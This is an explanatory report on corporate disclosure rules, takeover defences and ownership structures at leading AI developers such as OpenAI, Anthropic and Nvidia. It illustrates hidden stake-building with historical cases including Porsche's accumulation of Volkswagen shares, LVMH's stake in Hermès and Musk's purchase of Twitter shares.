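A separate SEC proposal would have made investors report very large derivative positions directly. SEC economists examined nine 13D filings and found that in five, the lead investor would have had to report earlier holdings under the proposal. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

Investors who agree to act together count as one holder, but outsiders may struggle to prove the agreement. Five investors with 4.9% each would all stay below the disclosure threshold, but together they would hold 24.5%, enough to win a vote at ordinary turnout with the support of a quarter of the other voters. In its letter *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported a proposal to clarify that a group can exist without an express agreement.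 The SEC issued guidance on groups instead of changing the text, according to its chair at the time, Gensler (2023), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership*.

Proposals from 2026 would remove some of the other traces that investors leave:

- In February, the SEC (2026) proposed that the public should see most funds' portfolios quarterly and not monthly.
- In April, regulators proposed raising the size at which private-fund advisers must file confidential reports from $150 million to $1 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Form PF* (2026).
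- In September, the SEC proposed to end the notices that large shareholders file when they urge others how to vote, which Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* criticises.

None of the three would change the 5% rule, but the last would make it harder to see a coalition forming.

### How activists used the ten-day window

Until February 2024, a buyer had ten days to file a 13D. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that defends boards against hostile investors, petitioned the SEC in 2011 to cut this to one day. It argued that electronic trading let buyers build large stakes before anyone knew. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) tested that argument on about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds from 1994 to 2007.

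The median fund reported a stake of 6.3%, and the figure did not grow over the period. About 45% of the funds filed eight to ten days after crossing 5%, but they did not report larger stakes. Their median was 6.2%, compared with 7.4% for funds that filed within a day. Trading volume on the day of the crossing was about five times normal. Bebchuk and colleagues infer that funds did most of their extra buying on that day and the next, so a shorter filing window would reduce it only a little. However, their data covered total trading volume, not the funds' own trades.

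The largest stakes matter more than the median for judging risk. A tenth of the funds reported stakes above 14.6%, and a twentieth reported stakes above 21.2%. Some of these funds may have bought a large block from one seller, but even then, the other shareholders learned that a fund held a fifth of the company only after it had acquired the stake.

More than a tenth of the funds filed late if the ten-day deadline is counted in business days, and more than a fifth did if it is counted in calendar days, as the SEC does. Doshi writes in *The Timing of Schedule 13D* that almost half of all filings were on time by business days but late by calendar days. Bebchuk and colleagues' figures suggest that the share was nearer a tenth.

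Late filers don't risk much. In September 2024, the SEC penalized 23 people and firms for late ownership reports, and the largest penalty was $750,000. That is 0.015% of a $5 billion stake, so a buyer like the one who tried to take over the $100 billion company can expect a negligible penalty for reporting late. In 2022, Elon Musk missed the deadline for reporting his Twitter stake and still bought the company.

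### Cutting the window to five business days

Before the SEC changed the deadline, its economists examined 2,371 filings by investors who had built their stakes mainly by trading on the market. According to a summary of their memo by the law firm Cooley (2023), 66% of these investors had their whole stake within five calendar days of crossing 5%, 92% had at least nine tenths of it, and 98% had at least three quarters.

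The economists estimated that a five-day deadline could spare other shareholders about $93 million a year. The estimate covers only what shareholders lose by selling to traders who hear of a campaign early and buy before the filing. The economists assumed that no activist would give up or change tactics, and said they could not predict how activists would respond. They expected little benefit for the 80% of filings that came from mergers, pay awards and other corporate events.

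The final rule allows five business days, usually seven calendar days, so its effect is probably smaller than the memo's figures imply. GAO reports that the SEC expected the rule to add about $54 million in outside professional costs.

The change would make little difference to the size of a stake in the $100 billion company. A buyer who bought a quarter of the shares normally traded each day would add about 1% of the company in ten calendar days and 0.7% in five business days. Other shareholders would find out a few days sooner, after the buyer had already been buying for months.

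In *Shrinking the 13D disclosure window will benefit non-activist investors*, Polk, Buchheit and colleagues (2024) expect the shorter window to cut the profit activists make by waiting to disclose, whatever the size of the target, which they consider good for ordinary investors. They base this projection on filings under the ten-day rule, so it can't show whether activists have since bought faster, bought less or stayed away.

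SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the rule, saying it "continues to rest on flawed economics" (Thomson Reuters, *Commissioner Peirce Criticizes SEC Adoption of Revised Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). Opponents fear that a shorter window would leave fewer activists willing to challenge bad managers, which is consistent with Ordóñez-Calafí and Bernhardt's model. Bebchuk and colleagues found that target companies' shares beat the market by about 6% in the weeks around the date an investor crossed the disclosure threshold, a gain that every remaining shareholder enjoys. They also point out that early disclosure gives the board time to adopt a poison pill, a rule that lets all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one holder passes a set percentage.

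Hipkins's *Invigorating Corporate Democracy* proposes restoring the ten-day filing deadline for investors who seek influence but not control. Its main example is Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with less than 0.02% of the shares. The example is odd because the fund never came near the 5% stake that triggers a filing, so no deadline could have stopped it. Engine No. 1 won because big institutions voted for its candidates. Someone could change the board of a listed AI company in the same way without filing a 13D, although the campaign for votes would be public.

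If the buyer wants an AI company for a private purpose, the quick poison pill that Bebchuk and colleagues count as a drawback might stop her. Exempting buyers who seek only influence would also invite abuse, since even the CMA found no clear line between influence and control at OpenAI. Still, the length of the disclosure deadline matters less than the derivatives and undeclared groups that the rule doesn't cover.

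### What companies did when they no longer had to report

A much larger change in disclosure came in 2001, when the United States raised its merger notification threshold. It did this mainly by exempting purchases of companies with assets between $10 million and $50 million, according to the American Economic Association. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) describes the same change by deal size, as a rise from $15 million to $50 million.

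In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, using data from before and after the change. A general merger boom should have affected both groups. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the increase to companies taking advantage of the lighter scrutiny. The reporting requirement had apparently been deterring mergers that don't appear in any record of blocked deals.

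Wollmann's data could not show that the extra mergers harmed customers, as Truth on the Market points out, but later research found signs that some did. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that companies shape deals to avoid notification, and that product prices then rise, as do the share prices of the buyer's competitors. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* likewise finds higher returns for both buyers and their competitors than in other mergers. Competitors would not normally profit from a merger that only made the buyer more efficient, so their gains suggest weaker competition.

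A single purchase of a leading AI developer would be far too large to avoid notification this way. Someone who bought many small data centre owners might avoid it, because each deal could fall below $134 million.

### AI deals outside the usual merger rules

In AI, large deals have more often escaped automatic review because of how they were structured. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Although Microsoft didn't buy the company, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business, which brought the deal within British merger law. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

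In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and hired Scale's chief executive. The shares carried no votes, and American merger notification rules apply only to voting shares.

Minority investments can also fall outside merger review. In 2024 the CMA found that Anthropic's business in Britain was too small for it to review Amazon's $4 billion investment in the company. It also found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic through its own investment. Companies don't have to notify the CMA of mergers, so the regulator has to find such deals itself. The size of Google's holding, about 14% with no voting rights, became public only in March 2025, when the New York Times reported it from court filings.

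The FTC used a different power, which lets it demand documents without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over the terms of their partnerships. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to share in the developers' revenue, to be consulted, and to limit the developers' dealings with other companies. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the invested money on their investors' computing services. A regulator can find out who has contractual power over an AI developer this way, but it has to know which companies to ask, and this inquiry took a year.

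### Registers of owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least 25%. The register was confidential, but investigators could search it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies registered to do business there.

Large operating companies never had to report their owners, so outsiders can learn as much about OpenAI as they could before the retreat. It matters more for the unfamiliar companies that buy land or shares on someone else's behalf. With a register of who owns or controls such companies, the Air Force office that spent eight months investigating Flannery Associates could probably have looked up the person who ran it, though not investors with small stakes. Britain still has a public register of people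 who own or control more than 25% of a company.

New York takes a more direct approach in its RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, which makes an ownership statement compulsory from January 1, 2027. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

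For a listed developer, or one with a listed parent company, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. A controlling stake in a listed company is usually smaller, so the list could be empty even when one person controls the company. Schedule 13D fills part of this gap for companies listed in the United States.

The developer must do the reporting, and it may know the name of an investment fund but not whose money is in it. A missing or false statement brings a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalties. That is small next to the value of a 5% stake in Anthropic, which was about $48 billion at the price investors paid in May 2026. The ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement is a much stronger incentive. But the act does not itself require developers to list lenders, suppliers or holders of special contractual rights, so a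 company that supplied all of a developer's computing power could stay off the list if it owned less than 5%.

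## Defences at AI companies: poison pills, special votes and foundations

American boards can usually act on an early warning. Directors can adopt a poison pill in a day, without a shareholder vote, after they learn that someone is buying shares. Other defences have to be in place beforehand, in the company's charter or in contracts with its shareholders. Defences can raise the price of control or delay it. At most of the leading AI companies, though, founders or a non-profit body hold the deciding votes, so an outsider could buy every share on the market without getting control.

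### What a poison pill does to a buyer

Suppose the board of the company with a billion shares at $100 each adopts a pill with a 15% trigger. Once a buyer reaches 15%, every other shareholder may buy one new share at $50 for each share she owns. If they all do, the company issues 850 million new shares and takes in $42.5 billion. It is then worth $142.5 billion, or about $77 a share. The buyer's stake has shrunk from 15% to 8.1%, and the shares she bought for $15 billion are worth $11.6 billion. The other shareholders gain the $3.4 billion she loses.

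Real pills are usually harsher. If every other shareholder may buy eight new shares at $50 for each old one, the buyer's stake falls to 1.9% and she loses $6.5 billion.

A buyer who wants power might accept a loss like that and try to buy enough shares to still hold half the votes after the dilution. She would need two thirds of the old shares under the milder terms and 90% under the harsher ones. Few owners would sell to her, because sellers would give up their right to the cheap new shares. The board could also adopt a second pill.

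Buyers almost never test a poison pill. The software company Trilogy did in 2008, when it deliberately crossed a 4.99% trigger at its competitor Selectica. Selectica's board doubled every other shareholder's holding, which cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to 3.3%, and then adopted a new pill. Delaware's courts upheld the board's actions.

A pill therefore raises the price of control, usually beyond what any bidder will pay. But the directors can cancel it at any time, so a determined buyer stops just below the trigger and tries to replace them.

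### Staggered boards, and how often defences stop bids

If all the directors stand for election every year, the buyer can win a majority of the board at one meeting. On a staggered board, only a third of them stand each year, and under Delaware law shareholders can't normally remove the others early without a good reason. The buyer therefore has to win two annual elections, which usually takes more than a year. A staggered board alone only delays a buyer, but combined with a poison pill it can end the bid, because few bidders can keep their financing and stay committed for that long.

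In 2010 the industrial gas company Air Products bid for its competitor Airgas, which had both defences. Air Products nominated three candidates for Airgas's board, and all three won. They then agreed with the other directors that Air Products' offer of $70 a share was too low. In February 2011 a Delaware judge let the board keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up. Another company agreed in 2015 to buy Airgas for $143 a share.

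Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. An effective staggered board, one that a buyer could not easily get around, cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14% and raised the target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. No bidder in their data got past such a board by winning elections.

The evidence that pills alone deter takeovers looks weaker. Robert Comment and William Schwert found in 1995 that pills had not systematically deterred takeovers, but that sellers got higher premiums at companies that had them. This comparison probably understates the effect of pills, because a company without one can adopt it overnight and so is also defended.

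Most of the boards in these studies would sell at some price, so for them a pill was largely a bargaining tool. A board that distrusted the buyer's purpose could use a pill to refuse to sell at any price, at least until shareholders replaced the directors.

Staggered boards have become less common. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that large American companies have mostly moved to electing every director annually.

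### The 5% pill at Williams

A pill can also cover gaps in the disclosure rules, because the board can decide which holdings count towards the trigger. The pipeline company Williams tried this in March 2020, after its share price collapsed along with the price of oil. Its one-year pill had a 5% trigger and treated investors as a single holder if they knowingly acted in parallel, even without an agreement. Among other things, the directors feared that an activist could quickly build a stake of more than 5% before federal rules required its disclosure.

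Shareholders sued, and in February 2021 the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick struck the pill down. She assumed for the sake of argument that a board may guard against rapid hidden buying, but held that this pill went much too far. It could have discouraged shareholders from ordinary conversations with one another about how the company was run. Delaware's Supreme Court agreed that November.

The ruling leaves boards without an easy defence against five undeclared allies who hold 4.9% each. Williams was not responding to a particular buyer, so a court might accept stricter terms from a board that had first identified a buyer and could show what that buyer intended.

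### Votes that are not for sale

Dual-class shares give some owners, usually founders, more votes per share than others. As long as the founders keep a majority of the votes, nobody can buy control on the market. These structures have become more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

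A buyer can't always get a founder's special votes by buying the founder's shares. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' ten-vote shares generally turn into one-vote shares when an outsider buys them. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 with about 13% of its shares. Someone who bought his whole stake would get about 13% of the votes, and Meta would become an ordinary company with scattered owners. An outsider could still pay Zuckerberg to vote as they wished, but he would have to keep his shares.

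Private companies can restrict who owns their shares. Many require the board's consent to a sale, or give existing investors a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares first at the price an outsider has offered. A right of first refusal delays the outsider and reveals the price, while a consent requirement lets the board block any buyer it dislikes. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would not recognise transfers made without its written consent. Some investors get around such rules by buying into a fund that already owns shares, but this normally gives them a claim on gains without a vote.

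### Government stakes and vetoes

A government review delays a purchase, while a veto lets the government block any buyer it opposes. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which carries a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. An ordinary stake gives it much less control. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without getting a seat on the board.

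In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in the leading AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to a public investment fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. By July Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give up 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

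A 5% stake without special rights would barely affect the price of control. A 50% voting stake would rule out a private majority, but it would give whoever directed the fund enormous influence, which would also be a danger to someone worried about concentrated power.

### Who can decide at each company

**OpenAI.** The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, adds that the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. Otherwise, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

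Other investors own more of the company but can't choose the board. In March, *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimated that Microsoft would own about 23%, SoftBank 13%, Amazon 6% and Nvidia 4% once all promised investments were complete. At the $852 billion valuation given in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), buying all four stakes would cost about $390 billion and still give the buyer no right to appoint a director. OpenAI filed the IPO paperwork in June but said that a listing might be some way off.

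**Anthropic.** Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering was 980 million Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026), so buying all of them would have cost $81 billion and given the buyer a little over 5% of the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Even someone who owned every Class A share would therefore have only 49.9% of that vote. Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of the co-founders, holds the Class F share, and any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

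The founders' majority doesn't let them choose the whole board, because another special share, Class T, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and don't run it day to day. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

According to Siegler, Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest shareholders in March, and Google held about 13%. As business partners, they hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. Those shares become Class A if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so a buyer of Google's shares could gain votes that Google cannot cast. Those votes would still fall within the 49.9%.

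The Class F arrangement has two weaknesses. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so a large outside holder would benefit from a split between founders. Lichtenberg explains that the share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then become staggered, according to KSL, and the trust would still choose most of its members.

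**Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia.** Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, with about 6% of its shares. Neither has a majority alone, so to win one, an outsider would need the support of both, or of one of them and many other shareholders.

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and later went public, selling the Class A shares described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Before the merger, Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, but the merger and the listing will have changed those percentages.

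Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, is the exception. Each share has one vote, all directors stand for election every year, and the chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4%. Its main protection is its size. Its market value passed $4 trillion in 2025, and at that value a 15% stake would cost $600 billion, even if the buying didn't push up the share price. Its board could also adopt a poison pill long before anyone acquired that much.

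| Company | Who has the deciding votes | Stock-market status | What an outside buyer faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints and removes all directors | Private; filed confidential papers in June 2026 | Unavailable without the foundation |
| Anthropic | The trust picks 4 of 7 directors; the founders have 50.1% of general votes | Listed in November 2026 | Unavailable without insiders |
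| Alphabet | Page and Brin, just over half (2025) | Listed | Unavailable if the two founders stay united |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | Listed | Unavailable without Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Musk, about 79% before the merger | Listed in 2026 | Unavailable while Musk keeps a majority |
| Nvidia | Scattered shareholders | Listed | Very high price; a pill could raise it and cause delay |

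### The $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI

Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of these defences. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, including control of the business. Investors had valued the whole of OpenAI at $157 billion four months earlier. Altman publicly turned the offer down within hours. The board rejected it unanimously that week, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

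Musk's group couldn't take its offer past the directors to the shareholders, because a charity has no shareholders. For the same reason, it couldn't build a small initial stake or frighten small owners into selling. The directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose, so they don't have to sell, however high the premium.

The bid may still have affected what other people paid. OpenAI was planning to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining whether the charity would get fair value. A written offer of $97.4 billion made a much lower figure hard to defend. In October 2025 the charity came out of the restructuring with a stake worth about $130 billion and kept its power over the board. But investors had by then raised their valuation of the whole company to $500 billion, so the bid may have had little effect on the size of the stake.

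The bid was also unusual because Musk had co-founded OpenAI, owned a competitor, and was suing to stop the restructuring. He offered to withdraw if OpenAI dropped its plan, and OpenAI later called the bid a sham. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The board might have considered an offer from a friendlier bidder for longer. Still, the episode showed that a buyer with nearly $100 billion needed the consent of a handful of OpenAI's directors and could not get it by raising money.

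### Winning over the insiders

That dependence on a handful of people is also the main objection to these defences. They stop outsiders from buying votes by giving the deciding power to a few founders, directors or trustees. Replacing, persuading or capturing those people might cost far less than buying shares.

OpenAI's history supports the objection. The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. When he came back, most of the directors who had removed him left, without anyone having to buy a share. Many of the foundation's current directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that the prospect of profits could sway them. OpenAI has kept the chair of its safety committee off the company's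 board, which should help.

Anthropic's defences also depend on a few people. Four founders can direct the Class F share. The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when the company filed to list, so three people could choose most of the board if the trust decides by majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. A few appointments could therefore change the trust's character without any sale of shares.

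The founders' financial reasons to resist will also weaken as they give away their shares. Each owned about 240 million shares at the listing, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. If four of them supported an outsider's plan that destroyed a third of the company's value, they would lose about $27 billion between them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of his or her shares, which would cut their combined loss to about $5 billion. The founders can keep their say in the Class F vote with just 2% of their present shares. At that level, where *S* in Grossman and Hart's rule is close to zero, the four would lose about $0.5 billion and everyone else almost $500 billion.

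But a low price on paper doesn't mean that anyone could buy control for that amount. Bribing a director is a crime, and American courts have long refused to uphold the sale of a board seat without the shares to back it. Billionaires are hard to tempt with money. An outsider who won over four founders would control only three board seats, and would still need the employees to overrule the trust. Directors may also side against whoever put them on the board, as Air Products' nominees did at Airgas. And any of these people could report the approach, whereas a shareholder who sells on an exchange doesn't know who is buying.

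This reply is convincing when the threat is an outsider with money, but less so when it is someone the insiders already trust or an insider who changes his mind. A founder with a majority of the votes already has control, so he doesn't need to buy shares or bribe anyone, and the defences protect him from other shareholders as effectively as they protect the company from outsiders. Employees are the remaining check at such a company, and Hadshar's argument implies that they will lose much of their leverage if AI systems can do their work.

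Capture is also harder to see than a purchase. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify its trust before some steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. No such notice would be required if the trustees or founders changed their minds. Outsiders also may not know who would succeed a founder, because each founder can keep a ranked list of successors confidential, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

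## Case histories of hidden accumulation

Few records exist of buyers winning over a company's insiders, but secret purchases are sometimes better documented because several buyers who hid large ones later faced courts or regulators. The case files show how much these buyers acquired before anyone else knew, and what it cost.

### Porsche and Volkswagen

In July 2005 the families that controlled the sports-car maker Porsche secretly decided to buy 80% of the ordinary shares of Volkswagen (VW), a much larger company. The state of Lower Saxony held the other 20%. *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of a German criminal case to reconstruct what followed.

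Porsche bought some VW shares directly and reported them. It built up the rest of its position with cash-settled options, which many people thought German law did not require it to disclose. It bought options that paid out if VW's share price rose and sold options that required it to pay if the price fell, so together they gained and lost money as shares would. Maple Bank, on the other side of the trade, hedged with VW shares, as is usual, then exchanged them for derivatives with other banks. No bank reported a holding above 4.9%, so no large new owner appeared in the disclosures.

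By March 4, 2008, Porsche held shares and options covering more than 61% of VW's ordinary shares. Six days later, Porsche denied press reports that it wanted 75%. That September, it publicly disclosed a stake of 35.14%, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*. On October 26, it announced that it had 42.6% in shares and 31.5% in options, or 74.1% in all.

Porsche revealed its hidden position in VW voluntarily, but it was in financial trouble. VW's ordinary shares had fallen 41% in a week, and Porsche's options had lost €15.7 billion, nearly as much as the €16.85 billion book value of its equity. Allen and colleagues argue that Porsche made the announcement to avoid insolvency. Other investors had borrowed and sold about 13% of VW's ordinary shares, betting that the price would fall, and now learned that less than 6% was available to buy back. The share price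 rose from about €211 to more than €1,005 in two trading days. These investors lost over €20 billion, and Porsche made at least €6 billion.

Porsche's hidden position was profitable until the crash. *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* reports that the company gained €6.83 billion on its options in the 2007/08 business year, out of a total profit of €8.6 billion. The same contracts then nearly ruined it. A cash-settled derivative hides a stake, but the buyer still bears the losses and may have to post cash as the price falls.

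Porsche passed 50% of VW's votes in January 2009 and then struggled to refinance a €10 billion loan. Qatar invested, and VW bought Porsche's car-making business in stages, finishing in 2012. The families' holding company still kept a majority of VW's votes, later 53.1%. Lower Saxony could block major decisions under a special law, so even 80% of the shares might not have let Porsche run VW as it liked. Prosecutors failed to convict anyone of market manipulation.

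The Schaeffler Group bought the same way as Porsche. In 2008 it revealed a position of almost 36% in the car-parts maker Continental, most of it held through cash-settled derivatives. The German regulator concluded that Schaeffler had not needed to report the derivatives.

### LVMH and Hermès

The luxury-goods group LVMH said that it wanted a financial investment in its competitor Hermès and had no plan to take control. But its bankers at Rothschild had presented scenarios for taking control three times between 2006 and 2008, according to the French market regulator AMF's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions à l’égard de la société LVMH* (2013).

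LVMH bought 4.9% of Hermès in 2001 and 2002 through subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Delaware. In 2008 it added cash-settled swaps covering another 12.37%, divided among three banks so that each contract stayed below 5%. LVMH helped the banks find Hermès shares to cover the swaps. About two thirds of these shares came from the accounts of a single owner, mostly in private deals that put little pressure on the market price. That December LVMH sold 84,284 of its Hermès shares. Without that sale, it would have passed 5% when Hermès cancelled some of its stock.

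LVMH's board apparently first heard about the swaps on October 21, 2010, nearly three years after the first one. One reason to act then was that accounting rules would soon have required LVMH to identify the contracts in its annual accounts. The board voted to ask the banks for shares instead of cash. Two days later LVMH announced that it owned 14.2% of Hermès, and by October 26 it had 17.1%.

LVMH paid about €1.16 billion, or €90 each, for the shares from the swaps, when it put its potential gain at more than €1 billion. The AMF fined the company €8 million, and its stake in Hermès eventually reached 22.6%, according to Reuters' *LVMH fined 8 million euros over Hermes stake-building*. In its own account, *Hermès*, LVMH stressed that the regulator had found no breach of the ownership thresholds. The AMF's main complaint was that LVMH should have disclosed the swaps in June 2010 but waited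 until October.

The stake never gave LVMH control, because Hermès is a partnership run by a firm that only the founder's descendants can own, and the family held nearly three quarters of the shares. Family members responded to the announcement by putting more than half of the company's shares into a joint holding company. In September 2014 LVMH agreed to hand its Hermès shares to its own shareholders and buy no more for five years (LVMH, 2014). It booked a gain of €2.81 billion after tax, according to LVMH's *Exceptional distribution of Hermès International shares* (2014). The fine was 0.3% of that gain. LVMH made a profit without winning influence because Hermès shares had roughly tripled in price.

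### Musk and Twitter

Elon Musk's broker began buying Twitter shares for him on January 31, 2022, with instructions to stay below 5% and keep the price from rising. By the end of March, Musk was telling Twitter's directors that he might join the board or buy the company. According to the SEC's (2025) complaint against him, he crossed 5% on March 14 and had more than 7% by March 24, when he was required to disclose his stake. He disclosed it on April 4, nine weeks after the buying began, when he had over 9%.

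Musk reached 5% in 30 trading days, about three times as fast as the buyer of the $100 billion company in the earlier price list. On March 27, before the public knew, he told one director that he owned at least 7%.

After missing the disclosure deadline, Musk bought about 13.2 million Twitter shares at an average of $39. The stock closed up 27% at $49.97 on the day he disclosed his stake. At that price, the same shares would have cost him $144 million more, close to the SEC's estimate that he underpaid by at least $150 million. Activists' targets typically rose by only about 3% on disclosure, so a famous buyer gains much more by delaying disclosure than a typical activist does.

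Musk paid about $2.6 billion, or $36 a share, for his initial 9% stake in Twitter. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill with a 15% trigger in mid-April, then accepted his offer of $54.20 a share ten days later. InvestmentNews' *Musk's trust to pay $1.5M to settle SEC's Twitter disclosure case* (2026) puts the price of the takeover at $44 billion. Buying this stake quietly saved Musk about $1.3 billion, or 3% of the takeover price. His late disclosure of the stake accounts for about a tenth of the saving.

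In December 2024 the SEC asked for more than $200 million to settle, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million over SEC Twitter Stake Case*. It sued the following month. In May 2026 it agreed to accept $1.5 million from a trust that Musk controls, with no admission of wrongdoing (SEC, *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003*, 2026). It also dropped its demand for the $150 million that Musk had allegedly saved by reporting late. A judge approved the settlement that July despite calling parts of it "red flags", according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (2026). The SEC described the penalty as the largest ever for this kind of violation, but it was 1% of the alleged saving, so reporting late would have been profitable even if Musk had been certain of getting caught.

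### Situational Awareness and SharonAI

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, bets on companies that supply AI infrastructure. One of them is SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power. The fund reported its stake as a passive investor, on Schedule 13G. Nothing suggests that it was trying to hide the stake or take control of the company, so the case shows how quickly a large stake can appear under the ordinary rules.

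Situational Awareness LP held 796,108 SharonAI shares at the end of March 2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP's holdings in SHARONAI HOLDINGS INC*. Three months later the fund reported a 19.9% stake. SharonAI's share price rose on the news, according to Benzinga's *SharonAI Stock Soars After Former OpenAI Researcher's Fund Increases Stake To 19.9%* (2026). In August another SEC filing showed a stake of 21.1%.

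That increase doesn't seem to come from new buying. Both filings list 1.7 million shares and warrants, which are rights to buy new shares from the company at a set price, for another 6.4 million, but the June percentage included only some of the warrants. Warrants carry no votes until the holder uses them, and the shares alone came to about 7% of SharonAI's existing Class A stock in June. The 21.1% figure was therefore much higher than the investor's share of the votes.

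The price the fund paid is not public. The reported holding was worth $457 million at the end of June, but SharonAI's share price had nearly quadrupled in three months. In July a cash crisis forced the fund to sell all its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The August filing may therefore describe an earlier position, or warrants that were not part of the sale. At the end of September the fund again held a SharonAI stake worth more than $440 million. The shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November. If the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $275 million on paper in under two months, but Hedgeweek says it is unclear whether the fund kept it.

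### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, said they bought silver to protect themselves from inflation. A jury later found that they had conspired to corner the market, which means holding so much of a commodity that anyone who has promised to deliver it must buy from you. By January 1980, after about six months of heavy buying, they and their Saudi partners held perhaps 200 million ounces in metal and futures contracts, commonly estimated to be a third of the silver outside government hands.

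The Hunt brothers' silver buying was hardly secret. Futures exchanges and their regulator receive reports of large positions, and the brothers had been known since 1974 for taking delivery of metal when most traders settled in cash. The price of silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to about $50 on January 18, 1980. Gold nearly quadrupled over the same period, so the brothers' buying does not account for the whole rise.

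On January 7, Comex, the New York exchange, limited each trader to contracts for 10 million ounces, far less than the Hunts had. On January 21 it began accepting only orders that reduced existing positions. With new buyers shut out, the price dropped to about $34 within a day. The Hunts complained that some of the exchange's board members stood to gain from a fall. High prices had also increased supply, as households sold cutlery and coins to be melted down.

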